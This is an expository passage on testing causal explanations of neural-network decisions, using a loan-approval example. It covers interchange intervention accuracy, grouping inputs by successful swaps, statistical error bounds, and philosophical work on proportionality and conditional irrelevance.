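The lender also needs to record its choice of map. It can test single units first, then rotations, then anything more flexible, and report the score for each. The claim should rest on the simplest map that scores about as well as the more complex ones. In the networks trained on a known formula, the test distinguished the two formulas when it used rotations but not when it used flexible maps. But *Parasite Features*, by Sutter and colleagues, shows that even rotations can join unrelated directions under stricter conditions.

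The applications held back for the final test should differ in kind from those used to fit the map. In the John-and-Mary task, testing on new names was enough, but testing on new sentences alone was not. For loans, the lender could hold back whole groups of employers, towns and income levels, and some applications that state income by the week, since a 45% ratio is the same in all of them.

The strongest control is to write down a prediction before anyone runs the network. The prediction should be about a case where the rival reasons disagree, such as the applicant with an income of $5,000, whom the 40% rule and the $1,600 rule treat differently. The lender can also predict the effect of an intervention, such as copying that applicant's ratio into the disputed application. Recording the date, the map and the expected decision prevents anyone from adjusting the map or the reason to fit the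 result. If the prediction fails, the rule may still hold for part of the range, such as for people on a salary but not for the self-employed.

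## What to do when a reason holds only part of the time

Suppose the ratio rule gets an IIA of 78% on the lender's network. The rule may be roughly right for everyone, with about a fifth of the swaps failing in every group of applicants, or it may be exactly right for salaried applicants and wrong for the self-employed. If 80% of applicants are salaried, 64% of randomly drawn pairs consist of two salaried applicants. The IIA is 78% if all of those swaps succeed and 39% of the others do. In the second case, only salaried applicants could rely on the reason, but the IIA is the same in both cases.

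In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger ask whether an analysis with a score of 70% is mostly successful or completely misleading. Early work avoided the question by looking for a set of inputs on which the explanation never failed. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) did this with 1,000 examples at a time and linked two examples if swaps between them succeeded in both directions. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, because a single failed swap breaks up a set. Li and colleagues relax the requirement and use the links to work out why an explanation fails.

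### Grouping inputs by which swaps succeed

Their diagnosis has four steps:

1. Keep the inputs that the network gets right. (A lender would keep them all, including possible mistakes.)
2. Find an alignment for the variable, for example with DAS. The diagnosis is for scores in the middle. Near the baseline there is little to diagnose, and near 100% there is little need.
3. Swap the variable between every two inputs, in both directions, and link the two if the network matches the high-level model both times. Then look for large groups in which almost every input has a link to every other.
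4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

In step 3, Li and colleagues accept a group if at least 98% of its pairs are linked. Finding the largest such group exactly would take too long, so they start from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn and add one input at a time. They remove the largest group they find and search again among the remaining inputs.

A high IIA inside a group is partly a result of this search, because the search picks inputs whose swaps succeed. It is better evidence if the group's members also share a trait that the search did not use, and if the classifier can pick out new inputs on which the explanation works.

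One can repair the reason by adding a missing variable, narrowing its scope, or combining it with another partial reason, depending on what the groups have in common.

### Adding a missing variable

Li and colleagues first tried the method on the network they had trained to compute (o1 AND o2) OR o3. In the loan version, this is the own-merit rule, which approves applicants who qualify alone or have a guarantor. They began by searching only for the final answer, with no intermediate steps. Using DAS, they found it almost perfectly at the last token and with an IIA of about 78% at an earlier one.

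The inputs split into one group where "o1 AND o2" was always false and another where it was always true. We would expect this split if the earlier site holds only o3, the guarantor. The table shows what happens when we copy the site from a source applicant who has no guarantor.

| Base qualifies alone | Source qualifies alone | Prediction if the site holds the decision | Result if it holds only the guarantor |
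|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | refuse | refuse |
| no | yes | approve | refuse |
| yes | no | refuse | approve |
| yes | yes | approve | approve |

The swap fails only when one applicant qualifies alone and the other doesn't. If the source has a guarantor, the prediction and the result are both "approve". If each of the three conditions were true half the time, the IIA would be 81%, close to the score Li and colleagues measured.

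"This site holds the decision" is right for applicants who don't qualify alone, since their decision depends only on the guarantor. For applicants who do qualify alone, the swaps succeed only because the network approves them all, whatever we copy.

The missing variable is whether the applicant qualifies alone. Li and colleagues added it to the high-level model and searched the network for it. They found it almost perfectly at one site and partially at an earlier one, where the inputs split into groups again. This time o1 was false throughout one group, which showed that the new variable had parts of its own. After two rounds they had recovered the formula that the network uses. This was an easy case, with three yes-or-no conditions and a network that was almost never wrong.

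An explanation can also leave out a variable without lowering the IIA. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend setting the parts that an explanation ignores to random values and checking whether the outcome changes. They compared over thirty measures of explanation quality on systems with known explanations, from gases to a processor chip. In six further tests with deliberately subtle errors, IIA detected two of the errors, while only the measures that included the random-value check detected all six.

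### Narrowing the scope

The second experiment used Gemma 2 2B, which read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The proposed reason was that the model finds the position of the right statement in the list and takes the name from there. To test this, Li and colleagues copied the whole vector at the last token of layer 15.

Only 24% of pairs had links. The well-explained group was mostly questions about the first three statements and the last one, and the rest were mostly about the fourth to the ninth. When a classifier assigned new inputs to the well-explained group by position alone, the IIA in that group was 90%. It rose to 98% when the classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

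The reason "the model found the answer by its position" is therefore defensible for questions about either end of the list. The well-explained group covers four positions, so most swaps within it should change the answer, and nearly all of them do. Anyone can also tell which statement a question is about before seeing test results. The more accurate classifier lacks this advantage because its boundary has no simple description. A lender with such a classifier could still test a disputed application by swapping the variable between it and members of the group.

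The third experiment shows how narrowing can go wrong. It uses the benchmark from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether a method can find one attribute of a thing without disturbing the others. A city's attributes, for example, include its country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. If we copy the continent variable from a sentence about Tokyo into "Paris is in the continent of", the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The *cause* score measures how often such changes happen. The same copy should leave the answer to "People in Paris speak" as "French", and the *isolation* score measures how often other attributes stay the same.

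DAS trains only for the first of these aims. Huang and colleagues added the second and called the result multi-task DAS. With Llama 2 7B, multi-task DAS averaged 60% across the two scores on cities, people and other things absent from the training data, compared with 57% for DAS and 41% for copying the whole vector. None of the methods they trained with labels could separate a city's language from its country.

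Li and colleagues used multi-task distributed alignment search to look for the language variable in Llama 3.1 8B. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on held-out data was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs had links. But the IIA was about 98% within each of two groups, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities.

The results do not show that the variable works for English and Spanish. If the base is San Francisco and the source is London, the language is English in both, so the high-level model predicts no change. A subspace with no influence on the language would also pass this test. Li and colleagues conclude that the method isolated the variable only by losing most of the information about language. This alignment needs to be replaced, since narrowing the claim would not fix it.

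A lender could make the same mistake with applicants who are all far over the debt limit, because swapping their debt ratios should never change a decision. Before narrowing a reason, one should recompute the score within the group using only swaps for which the reason predicts a different output.

### Combining partial reasons

Position alone does not explain the model's answers in the middle of a list, because the model also uses other information. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found this using pairs of inputs for which each possible mechanism predicts a different answer. In one example, the base input is a list in which Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source input, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the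 vector at the last token from the source to the base.

| What the copied vector carries | Value in the source | Answer in the base |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the right statement | second | jam |
| The name in the question | Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the answer | pie | pie |
| None of these | – | tea |

In a list of 20 groups, position accounted for only about 20% of the results for groups in the middle, where the signal spread over neighboring groups. The name in the question and the pointer made up for much of this imprecision. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture of position, name and pointer in nine models from three families.

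The model could also have answered "pie" because the vector already held the answer itself. To rule this out, the researchers used sources whose answer, such as "cod", did not appear in the base. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the vector at the same layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later. At the earlier layer, the vector apparently held a pointer to something the base did not contain.

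They then built a causal model with all three variables, which gives each group *i* in the list a score:

score(i) = position weight × (height at i of a bell curve centered on the indicated position) + name weight, if i contains the name + pointer weight, if the pointer leads to i

The bell curve is wider in the middle of the list, and the weights come from fitting the model to interventions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predicted probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to the network's. An exact position alone scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely. An exact position combined with the other two variables scored 0.85, so part of the improvement came from letting the position be imprecise. These scores compare averages over many interventions, so they describe the network's typical behavior better than they describe any single answer.

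Here all three variables can influence the same answer, whereas Pîslar and colleagues assign each input to one of several high-level models. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z. Up to layer 4, the network held the numbers separately, and by layer 11 it held only the total. In the layers between, no single high-level model fitted every input. A combined model might describe the network as adding X and Y first when X is at most 3, and Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6.

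One can always reach an IIA of 100% by claiming less. The statement "the network adds the three numbers" passes at every layer because it specifies no intermediate steps. The equivalent in the loan case is "the network reached its decision from the application". Pîslar and colleagues therefore report a second figure, *strength*, the share of inputs assigned to a model that specifies intermediate steps.

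In a task with 64 logic expressions, single models covered at most half of the inputs when the required IIA was 100%, while one combination of models covered 75% and another 88%. When the required IIA was 80%, single models covered every input, so combining them added nothing. A lender who reports an IIA should therefore also report the share of applications it covers.

These results are weaker than they may appear because the procedure assigns inputs to a model using the same swaps that determine that model's score, and it scores each model only on swaps between its own inputs. The procedure also produces only a list of inputs. To get a reason that can be applied to new cases, the lender would still have to work out what the listed applicants have in common and test that description on other applicants.

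### Putting an error bound on a score

An IIA comes from a limited number of swaps, and another sample would give a somewhat different figure. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, sets out how to calculate the uncertainty. The evaluator first states which inputs the claim covers, how the test chooses its interventions, and what counts as success. If the evaluator fixes the number of swaps, n, in advance and draws each one independently, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the true IIA differs from the measured one by no more than

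√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

Suppose 390 of 500 swaps succeed, or 78%, and we want 95% confidence, so δ is 0.05. The natural logarithm of 2/δ, or 40, is 3.69. Dividing that by 1,000, twice the number of swaps, gives 0.00369, and the square root is 0.061. So with 95% confidence, the true IIA is between about 72% and 84%. Narrowing the margin to two percentage points either way would take about 4,600 swaps.

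The bound is wider if the lender had more freedom to choose which result to report. A lender who checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks good has to replace δ with 6δ/(π²n²), and one who tests 20 sites and reports the best has to divide δ by 20.

| How the lender got 78% from 500 swaps | Range for the true IIA |
|---|---|
| One site, number of swaps fixed in advance | 72% to 84% |
| Best of 20 sites, number fixed in advance | 70% to 86% |
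| One site, free to stop at any time | 65% to 91% |

The swaps must also be independent for the bound to hold, so the lender should draw a new base and a new source for each one. Li and colleagues tested all 130,816 pairs of 512 prompts in the list task, but each prompt appears in 511 of those pairs. Entering 130,816 as n would make the result look far more certain than it is.

These formulas are cautious because they ignore how much the results vary. Asiaee also gives bounds that use the observed variation, and they need far fewer runs when nearly every intervention succeeds. One test on the John-and-Mary task checked whether 13 components of GPT-2 small restore at least 90% of the model's normal behavior on average. Confirming this took 102 runs with the sharper bound and 1,875 with the simpler one.

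A bound applies only to the kind of intervention tested. Asiaee compared a network that reads handwritten digits with a reduced version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each of those units had a 10% chance of being part of a swap, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

A range of 72% to 84% does not show whether the ratio rule is roughly right for everyone or exactly right for some. To find out, the lender needs a score and a bound for each group, calculated from new swaps that were not used to find the groups.

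Random tests can easily miss a small group for which the reason fails. Méloux and colleagues show that if an explanation is wrong on a fraction p of inputs, the number of interventions needed to detect this is proportional to 1/p, regardless of the network's size. If 1% of swaps produce errors, about 300 swaps give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The ratio rule could pass 300 random swaps and still fail for every member of a group that makes up one applicant in 500. If the disputed application comes from such a group, the lender should deliberately test applicants from that group and report the rule's score for them separately.

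## Choosing between a more general and a more specific reason

Even when a reason passes every causal test, we may still have to choose how specifically to state it. Suppose the lender's network refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income, and also anyone whose credit history is shorter than two years. Our applicant has a ratio of 45% and ten years of credit history. The lender could say that the ratio was 45%, that it was over 40%, or that the application had either a high ratio or a short history. All three statements are true. Setting the ratio to 35% makes all three false and turns the refusal into an approval, so we can't use that intervention to choose between them.

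### The pigeon that pecks at red

The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced the standard example in 1992, in a debate over whether brain states leave anything for mental states to cause. A pigeon trained to peck only at red targets sees a scarlet one and pecks. The target was scarlet, red and colored, and any of these properties could be the cause.

The table compares the pigeon's behavior with what each description predicts. We take "because it was scarlet" to imply that the pigeon pecks at scarlet targets and no others, and we read the other two descriptions the same way.

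| Target | What the pigeon does | "Scarlet" | "Red" | "Colored" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | pecks | peck | peck | peck |
| Crimson | pecks | no peck | peck | peck |
| Green | doesn't peck | no peck | no peck | peck |
| Cyan | doesn't peck | no peck | no peck | peck |

Only "red" gets every row right. "Scarlet" leaves out crimson, and "colored" wrongly includes green and cyan. In *Proportionality* (2021), Woodward calls these faults *omission* and *falsity*. Omission means leaving out a dependence that exists, such as the pigeon's response to other shades of red, and falsity means describing one that doesn't.

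Yablo holds that in this case the red color caused the pecking and the scarlet color did not. Woodward treats proportionality as a matter of degree that doesn't decide whether a causal claim is true. On this view, a lender who cites a ratio of 45% has said nothing false, but the applicant still has to guess whether 43% would have been low enough.

### Writing the causes as variables

Woodward writes such claims as small causal models to compare them precisely. An early version of proportionality, from 2010, had two requirements. The claim should give accurate information about when each state of the effect occurs, and it should give no other information, so different values of the cause should go with different values of the effect. The variable "red or not red" meets both requirements. A variable that records the exact shade, with a rule for which shades produce pecking, meets only the first,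 because scarlet and crimson have the same effect.

Woodward has since dropped the second demand, in response to an objection from the philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose a quantity Y depends on X, and Y is 6 when X is either 3 or 22. If X is 3, it is fine to say that Y is 6 because X is 3, even though 22 would also have made Y 6. Woodward now requires only that a claim represent as many of the real dependencies as possible and no false ones. By that standard, the exact shade with its rule is as good a reason as "red".

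Hitchcock (2021), in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, gives the example of a 32-pound picture that falls off the wall because its hook holds only up to 20 pounds. "It fell because it weighed 32 pounds" seems too specific, and "because it weighed more than 20 pounds" seems right. But we can also state the weight and the rule separately, by saying that the picture weighed 32 pounds and that the hook fails above 20. This explanation includes the exact weight and fully describes how the fall depends on it.

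The ratio rule has the same form, with 45% as the actual value and 40% as the limit. The choice of detail matters most when a reason has to fit into a single phrase, such as "because of a debt ratio of 45%", which must both name the cause and suggest the rule.

### What happens if any variable is allowed

Franklin-Hall argues that the preference for "red" depends on which variables we consider. On the interventionist account, almost anything with two possible values can be a variable, so we may use one whose values are "scarlet" and "cyan". Changing the target from scarlet to cyan stops the pecking, and each value corresponds to one response. A claim using this variable isn't false about crimson or green, because it doesn't cover them. It therefore meets both of the 2010 demands, just as "red or not red" does.

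A specific reason for any event can satisfy proportionality if it contrasts the exact circumstances with an equally exact alternative in which the event wouldn't have happened. A lender, for example, could say "because the ratio was 45% rather than 36%". Proportionality, taken literally, therefore gives no reason to prefer the more general statement.

A possible fix is to require the variable to cover the full range of circumstances that would produce or prevent the effect, which Franklin-Hall calls *exhaustivity*. This requirement favors "red or not red" over "scarlet or cyan", but it favors an even broader variable over both. The pigeon would also peck if someone offered it food, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. A variable that is 1 if the target is red or any of these things happens, and 0 otherwise, therefore covers more circumstances than "red or not red".

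An exhaustive reason covers every way the outcome could have come about. Ecologists might explain a shortage of rabbits by an increase in foxes. The exhaustive explanation would be that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or an outbreak of rabbit flu, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens. By the same standard, the lender would have to tell our applicant that the application met at least one of the network's grounds for refusal, which is true of everyone the network refuses.

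Franklin-Hall also considers adding stability, a preference for causal claims that still hold when background conditions change. This should favor "red" over the long list, since each item on the list needs its own conditions, such as light for the target and moving air for the smell of food. But if we write those conditions into the variable ("a red target in good light, or food in moving air, ..."), the claim holds whatever the background conditions, even though it is now longer and no more informative about what happened.

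So interventionists need to limit which variables an explanation can use. One option is to admit only variables that match natural divisions in the world, but Woodward wants to avoid such metaphysical commitments. The philosopher John Campbell suggests preferring variables that people can currently manipulate. Franklin-Hall objects that the best explanation would then depend on the tools available at the time. In the loan case it would also depend on who is asking, because an engineer can set the network's activations and an applicant can't.

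### A reply based on which changes would have worked

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, defends the interventionist account by comparing the interventions each explanation identifies. "Red or not red" covers every what-if question that "scarlet or cyan" covers, because scarlet is red and cyan is not. It also covers others, such as what the pigeon would do if the target were crimson or green.

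The long list doesn't improve on "red" in this way. It adds some answers, but we can no longer tell from it whether changing the target's color alone would have stopped the pecking. The list is compatible with someone tickling the pigeon, in which case the pigeon would have pecked at a green target too.

Blanchard therefore counts wider coverage as a merit only if the added circumstances can't occur together with those already covered. A target can't be both scarlet and crimson, but a pigeon can see a red target while someone tickles it. This revised form of exhaustivity ranks "red" above "scarlet or cyan" but doesn't rank "red" against the long list.

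A second principle settles that comparison. If a reason combines several independent factors, but changing the outcome would have required changing only a particular one of them, it is better to cite that factor alone. The combined reason suggests other changes that would have achieved nothing. An applicant who hears "high ratio or short history" might wait a year for the credit history to grow, but this would not help our applicant, who already has ten years of it.

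This handles near-empty reasons well as long as the variables are explicit. The lender's high-level model lists the ratio and the length of the credit history separately, and either can change without the other. Ordinary descriptions are harder to handle because they can cover several things. "A red target" could be a red tile or a red shirt, and if the pigeon saw the tile, changing the shirt's color would have done nothing. Blanchard replies that the phrase refers to the particular target the pigeon saw. In the survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, the philosopher Ezra Rubenstein nevertheless warns that Blanchard's test may count many ordinary causes as lists in disguise unless we add an account of which properties are natural.

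"The applicant had missed a payment" is a cause of this kind. It could refer to a credit card payment or a phone bill, and if the applicant missed only the card payment, paying the phone bill earlier would not have changed the decision. The lender can solve this by giving both the rule and the instance: the network refuses anyone who has missed a payment, and this applicant missed a card payment in March. Blanchard recommends a similar combination for a puzzle about islands and bridges. No route crosses every bridge once and returns to its start if any island has an odd number of bridges. To explain why a particular set of islands has no such route, one should state this rule and say which islands have an odd number of bridges.

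The reply works less well against Franklin-Hall's other objection, that proportionality can't favor the higher level. "Red" is a better explanation than "scarlet or cyan", but a stronger low-level rival gives the exact shade together with the full rule for which shades produce pecking. That explanation answers every question about color that "red" answers. It ranks lower only if we keep the requirement, which Woodward dropped, that an explanation leave out distinctions that make no difference. Blanchard is inclined to keep this requirement but doesn't argue for it. Without it, the lender may say "over 40%" but has no general reason to think this better than giving the exact ratio and the limit.

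Woodward has a separate answer to the long list, and Blanchard describes and endorses it. Scientists treat factors as separate variables when they can manipulate each one independently and the factors work through different pathways. If we blindfold the pigeon, red targets no longer make it peck but tickling still does, and a single combined variable would hide this. Researchers can check for separate pathways in a network. If they find the ratio and the credit history in different subspaces, and can swap either one without disturbing the other, the stated reason should keep them separate.

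### Putting a number on proportionality

*Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation* (Gebharter and Eronen, 2023) measures proportionality using *entropy*, a standard way to quantify uncertainty. To compute the entropy of a variable, we multiply the probability p of each value by log₂(1/p) and add up the results. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

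Let C be the cause and E the effect. H(E | C) is the average uncertainty that remains about the effect once we have set the cause and know its value. H(C | E) is the average uncertainty that remains about the cause once we know the effect. H(C, E) is the entropy of the two together. The *normalized variation of information*, or NVI, is

NVI = [H(E | C) + H(C | E)] / H(C, E)

and proportionality is 1 − NVI. It is 1 if each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the effect, and 0 if knowing either tells us nothing about the other. The two terms on top correspond to Woodward's two demands from 2010. The first grows if the cause leaves the effect uncertain, and the second grows if the cause includes distinctions that make no difference.

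We can apply this to the pigeon by showing it the four targets equally often. For the variable "scarlet or not scarlet", the calculation is as follows:

1. In a quarter of the trials the target is scarlet and the pigeon certainly pecks, so no uncertainty remains. In the other three quarters it pecks one time in three, which leaves 0.918 bits. The average, H(E | C), is 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689.
2. When the pigeon pecks, which is half the time, the target is equally likely to be scarlet or not, which leaves 1 bit. When it doesn't peck, the target is certainly not scarlet. The average, H(C | E), is 0.5.
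3. The possible combinations are scarlet with a peck (probability 1/4), not scarlet with a peck (1/4), and not scarlet without a peck (1/2). Their entropy, H(C, E), is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5.
4. NVI is (0.689 + 0.5) / 1.5 = 0.793, so proportionality is about 0.21.

The next table gives the results for all four variables. Its last column shows a second measure, the *specificity* of the cause, which is the share of the uncertainty about the effect that disappears when we set the cause, or [H(E) − H(E \| C)] / H(E).

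| Cause variable | H(E given C) | H(C given E) | H(C, E) | Proportionality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red or not | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact shade | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Scarlet or not | 0.69 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Colored or not | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

"Red or not" has the highest proportionality, as Yablo's example suggests it should. But a coarser variable isn't always more proportional. The exact shade, which has four values, is more proportional than "scarlet or not", which has two.

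"Red" and the exact shade have the same specificity, and Gebharter and Eronen think specificity matters more. If explaining an effect means answering what-if questions about it, the best cause is the one from which we can learn the most about the effect, which is what specificity measures. They prove that a higher-level cause can never be more specific than the lower-level cause that determines it. The exact shade determines whether a target is red, so we can learn from the shade anything about the pecking that we can learn from "red". By the same reasoning, we can't learn more about the decision from a debt ratio read from a layer's activations than from the activations themselves.

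A higher-level explanation is at best as good as the lower-level one for answering what-if questions. Gebharter and Eronen set aside practical advantages, such as being easier to understand or compute, but agree that these can favor the higher level.

The two measures can also rank reasons in opposite orders. Suppose the pigeon pecks at every scarlet target but at only four out of five crimson ones.

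| Cause variable | Proportionality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Red or not | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Exact shade | 0.37 | 0.82 |

"Red" is still more proportional, but it is now less informative about what the pigeon will do. Gebharter and Eronen expect such small differences to be common in real systems. For example, a mental state might produce an effect with a probability of 0.70 when one brain state underlies it and 0.69 when another does. They prove that a higher-level cause is at least as proportional as the lower-level one when there are no such differences, and show that it can be more proportional even when there are. Only measurement can settle how often this happens.

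Franklin-Hall's objection still applies to both numbers, since both depend on which inputs we include. If we show the pigeon only scarlet and cyan targets, the variable "scarlet or cyan" scores perfectly on proportionality. If we leave out crimson, "scarlet or not" scores as well as "red or not". The lender therefore has to fix the range of applicants first, as with the causal tests.

### When losing some information is acceptable

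People say that smoking causes lung cancer and seldom specify smoking at least 100,000 high-tar cigarettes over twenty years, although the more specific claim would convey more about how the risk depends on smoking. In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* (2021), Kinney and Lombrozo describe this as *lossy compression*, which means shrinking a file by discarding some of its content. They argue that people often prefer causal claims that lose information, whereas Woodward's proportionality always favors the claim that keeps it.

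They defend the practice by pointing to what people do with an explanation. Suppose that smoking twenty Marlboros a day is slightly more dangerous than smoking twenty cigarettes of another brand. Someone who wants to avoid lung cancer should give up either brand, so knowing the difference doesn't help them. Similarly, if a pigeon pecks at red targets but sometimes ignores crimson ones, someone who wants to prevent pecking altogether will remove all the red targets, whatever their shade. The difference does matter to a trainer who needs the pigeon to peck every time, because scarlet works better.

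When Kinney and Lombrozo wrote, the claim about what people prefer had only indirect support, and they knew of no study that had tested it directly for general causal claims. In one related experiment, people asked to explain why items belonged to a category tended to rely on a single feature that fitted most items, even though a more awkward combination fitted all of them.

In his reply to Kinney and Lombrozo, Woodward finds it plausible that people give up some information to serve other goals, but he doubts that there is one correct way to weigh the two. He distinguishes these trade-offs from compression that loses almost no relevant information. For example, the temperature and pressure of a thin gas preserve nearly everything about its molecules that matters to its other large-scale properties.

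A lender can decide how much detail to leave out by considering the applicant. Suppose the network's limit is 40% for most people but 42% for those with a large deposit. "The network refuses applicants above 40%" leaves out the exception for large deposits. An applicant at 45% with a small deposit can still rely on this reason, because getting below 40% will be enough. But for an applicant at 41% who could use savings to increase their deposit, the exception may be the most useful fact about the decision.

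### A rule for two reasons that both pass

The following steps combine these results. They apply only to reasons that have already passed the causal tests, because proportionality can't always detect a factor that merely accompanies the cause. Rubenstein's survey gives the example of a coin whose value varies reliably with its size and shape. The value also varies with the sound the coin makes when it hits the floor, but the value doesn't produce the sound.

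1. Use the same decision, foil and range of inputs for both reasons, and write down each variable's values and the rule that links them to the decision.
2. If either reason gives a wrong answer to a what-if question within that range, correct it or state the exception.
3. If one reason answers all the questions the other answers and also covers more values of the same quantity, choose it. "Over 40% rather than under" beats "45% rather than 36%".
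4. If the broader reason adds independent factors that made no difference to this decision, choose the narrower one. "The ratio was over 40%" beats "the ratio was high or the history was short".
5. If the broader reason only drops detail, choose it when the detail would not change what the reader does. Otherwise keep the detail.

These steps don't always favor one reason. For example, "the ratio was 45% and the limit is 40%" and "the ratio was over the 40% limit" give the same answers about the refusal. Hitchcock would keep the exact number if it also helps to explain other outcomes, just as the picture's weight determines both whether it falls and what it costs to ship. The lender might also use the exact ratio to set an interest rate.

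The steps also don't apply to causes at different points in one causal chain. A network might compute the ratio at one layer, then combine it with the credit history into a risk flag at a later layer. The ratio and the flag are then separate causes of the refusal, and which one to cite depends on whether the reader wants to know what set the flag or how the network used the flag.

Finally, two factors can each be enough for a refusal. If our applicant had a ratio of 45% and only one year of credit history, the lender would still refuse the loan if only one of these were corrected. The lender should therefore give both reasons, "the ratio was over 40%" and "the history was under two years", and tell the applicant that both have to change.

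## Deciding which lower-level detail can be left out

"The ratio was over 40%" leaves out nearly everything that happened inside the lender's network. Unlike the applicant's shoe size, the activations at layer 24 mattered to the refusal, since changing enough of them would have produced an approval. The lender can still leave them out if they affected the decision only by determining the ratio.

Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, calls this relation conditional independence, or conditional irrelevance. Let E be the effect, L the lower-level variables and U the higher-level variable. L is irrelevant to E, given U, if three conditions hold:

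1. Some interventions on L change E.
2. Some interventions on U change E.
3. Once an intervention has fixed U, no further change to L that is compatible with U's value changes E.

A gas comes close to meeting these conditions. A full description of its molecules needs six numbers for each one, over 10²⁴ in all. But almost every arrangement of the molecules that fits a given temperature and volume produces the same pressure, so we can explain the pressure without mentioning any individual molecule.

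Woodward concludes that conditional irrelevance makes the shorter explanation permissible, because it omits nothing that matters to the effect, but doesn't make the longer explanation worse. People use the shorter one because they can't measure 10²⁴ numbers or calculate with them. This reason applies only partly to neural networks, since a computer can easily calculate the output from the activations. But a person can't follow that calculation, so the lender still has a reason to give the shorter explanation.

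Exact irrelevance is the strictest case. Woodward also allows irrelevance that holds for most values, for the values most likely to occur, or only approximately. A lender who relies on one of these weaker versions should expect some applicants with the same ratio to get different decisions.

### Which of the two units was active?

We can check the conditions by hand in the small equality network from Geiger and colleagues. Its units h1 and h2 together record whether the first pair of inputs is equal, and they affect the output only through their sum, p. The table gives the raw output for four settings of the two units, with the answer in brackets.

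| h1, h2 | p | Second pair equal | Second pair unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.01 (no) | 0 (yes) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.01 (no) | 0 (yes) |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0.02 (no) | 0 (yes) |
| 2, 0 | 2 | 0.02 (no) | 0 (yes) |

When the inputs are 0 or 1, an unequal first pair activates exactly one of the units. The top two rows are identical, so which unit is active makes no difference. "The first pair was unequal and the second was equal" therefore fully explains the answer "no".

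Setting both units to 1 doubles the raw output from 0.01 to 0.02 but leaves the answer unchanged. This detail is irrelevant to explaining the answer but relevant to explaining the raw output.

Under the alignment map, however, two equal activations count as an equal pair, so setting both units to 1 also changes the high-level value. Setting one unit to 2 and the other to 0, as the input pair (2, 0) would, leaves the high-level value unchanged and again gives a raw output of 0.02.

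Whether a lower-level detail is irrelevant depends on the effect we want to explain. Woodward notes that temperature and pressure are enough to explain much of a gas's behavior, but explaining its specific heat, the energy needed to warm it, requires quantum mechanics. In the loan case, "Why was I refused?" and "How close was I to being approved?" are about different effects. If every ratio above 40% leads to a refusal, the exact ratio is irrelevant to the first question but may be the whole answer to the second.

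### Causes with no single effect

Total cholesterol violates the third condition. Rubenstein and colleagues use this example to show how an abstraction can fail, and *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) illustrates the problem with invented numbers.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
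| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

The effect of setting total cholesterol to medium depends on how we do it. The probability is 10% if we raise HDL and 80% if we raise LDL. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation *ambiguous*.

Data from past cases can hide the ambiguity. In their imaginary population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, so about 61% of people with medium cholesterol have heart disease, compared with 40% of those with low cholesterol. Someone surveying this population might conclude that going from low to medium raises the risk by about 21 percentage points, but that figure is wrong whether the increase comes from HDL or LDL.

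A randomized trial of a drug that raises only LDL would also hide the ambiguity, because it would give a clear result of 80% and nothing in the data would show that another drug could give 10%. Spirtes and Scheines would rather report the whole range, weight the possibilities by how likely they are, or admit that the effect is unknown.

An ambiguous manipulation can still have a definite effect. In a second version of the example, the probability of heart disease at medium cholesterol is 30% whichever kind is high, so we can leave out the two kinds when explaining heart disease. We still need them to explain another disease that depends only on HDL and has a probability of 90% if HDL is high and 20% if it is low.

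To handle ambiguous variables, *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires modellers to state how they would carry out each high-level intervention, for example by using only diets with similar effects on HDL and LDL. However, *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) suggests that many everyday causal claims concern variables whose effects depend heavily on how someone changes them, so even a weak consistency requirement may fail.

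Counting an action as an intervention only if it gives the expected result makes a claim impossible to refute. In an example from *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025), an action counts as an intervention on total cholesterol alone only if it preserves the usual relation between cholesterol and heart disease. A diet that disturbs the relation then doesn't count, so it can't show that the model is wrong. A lender would make the same mistake by dismissing every failed swap as "not really a change in the ratio".

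### Grouping states by their effects

*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* proposes a method for choosing variables based on whether their values have determinate effects. Each value of a high-level variable covers a set of lower-level states. The value has a *determinate* effect if every state in the set leads to the same outcome, or to the same probability for each outcome. Among variables whose values all have determinate effects, the method chooses the coarsest.

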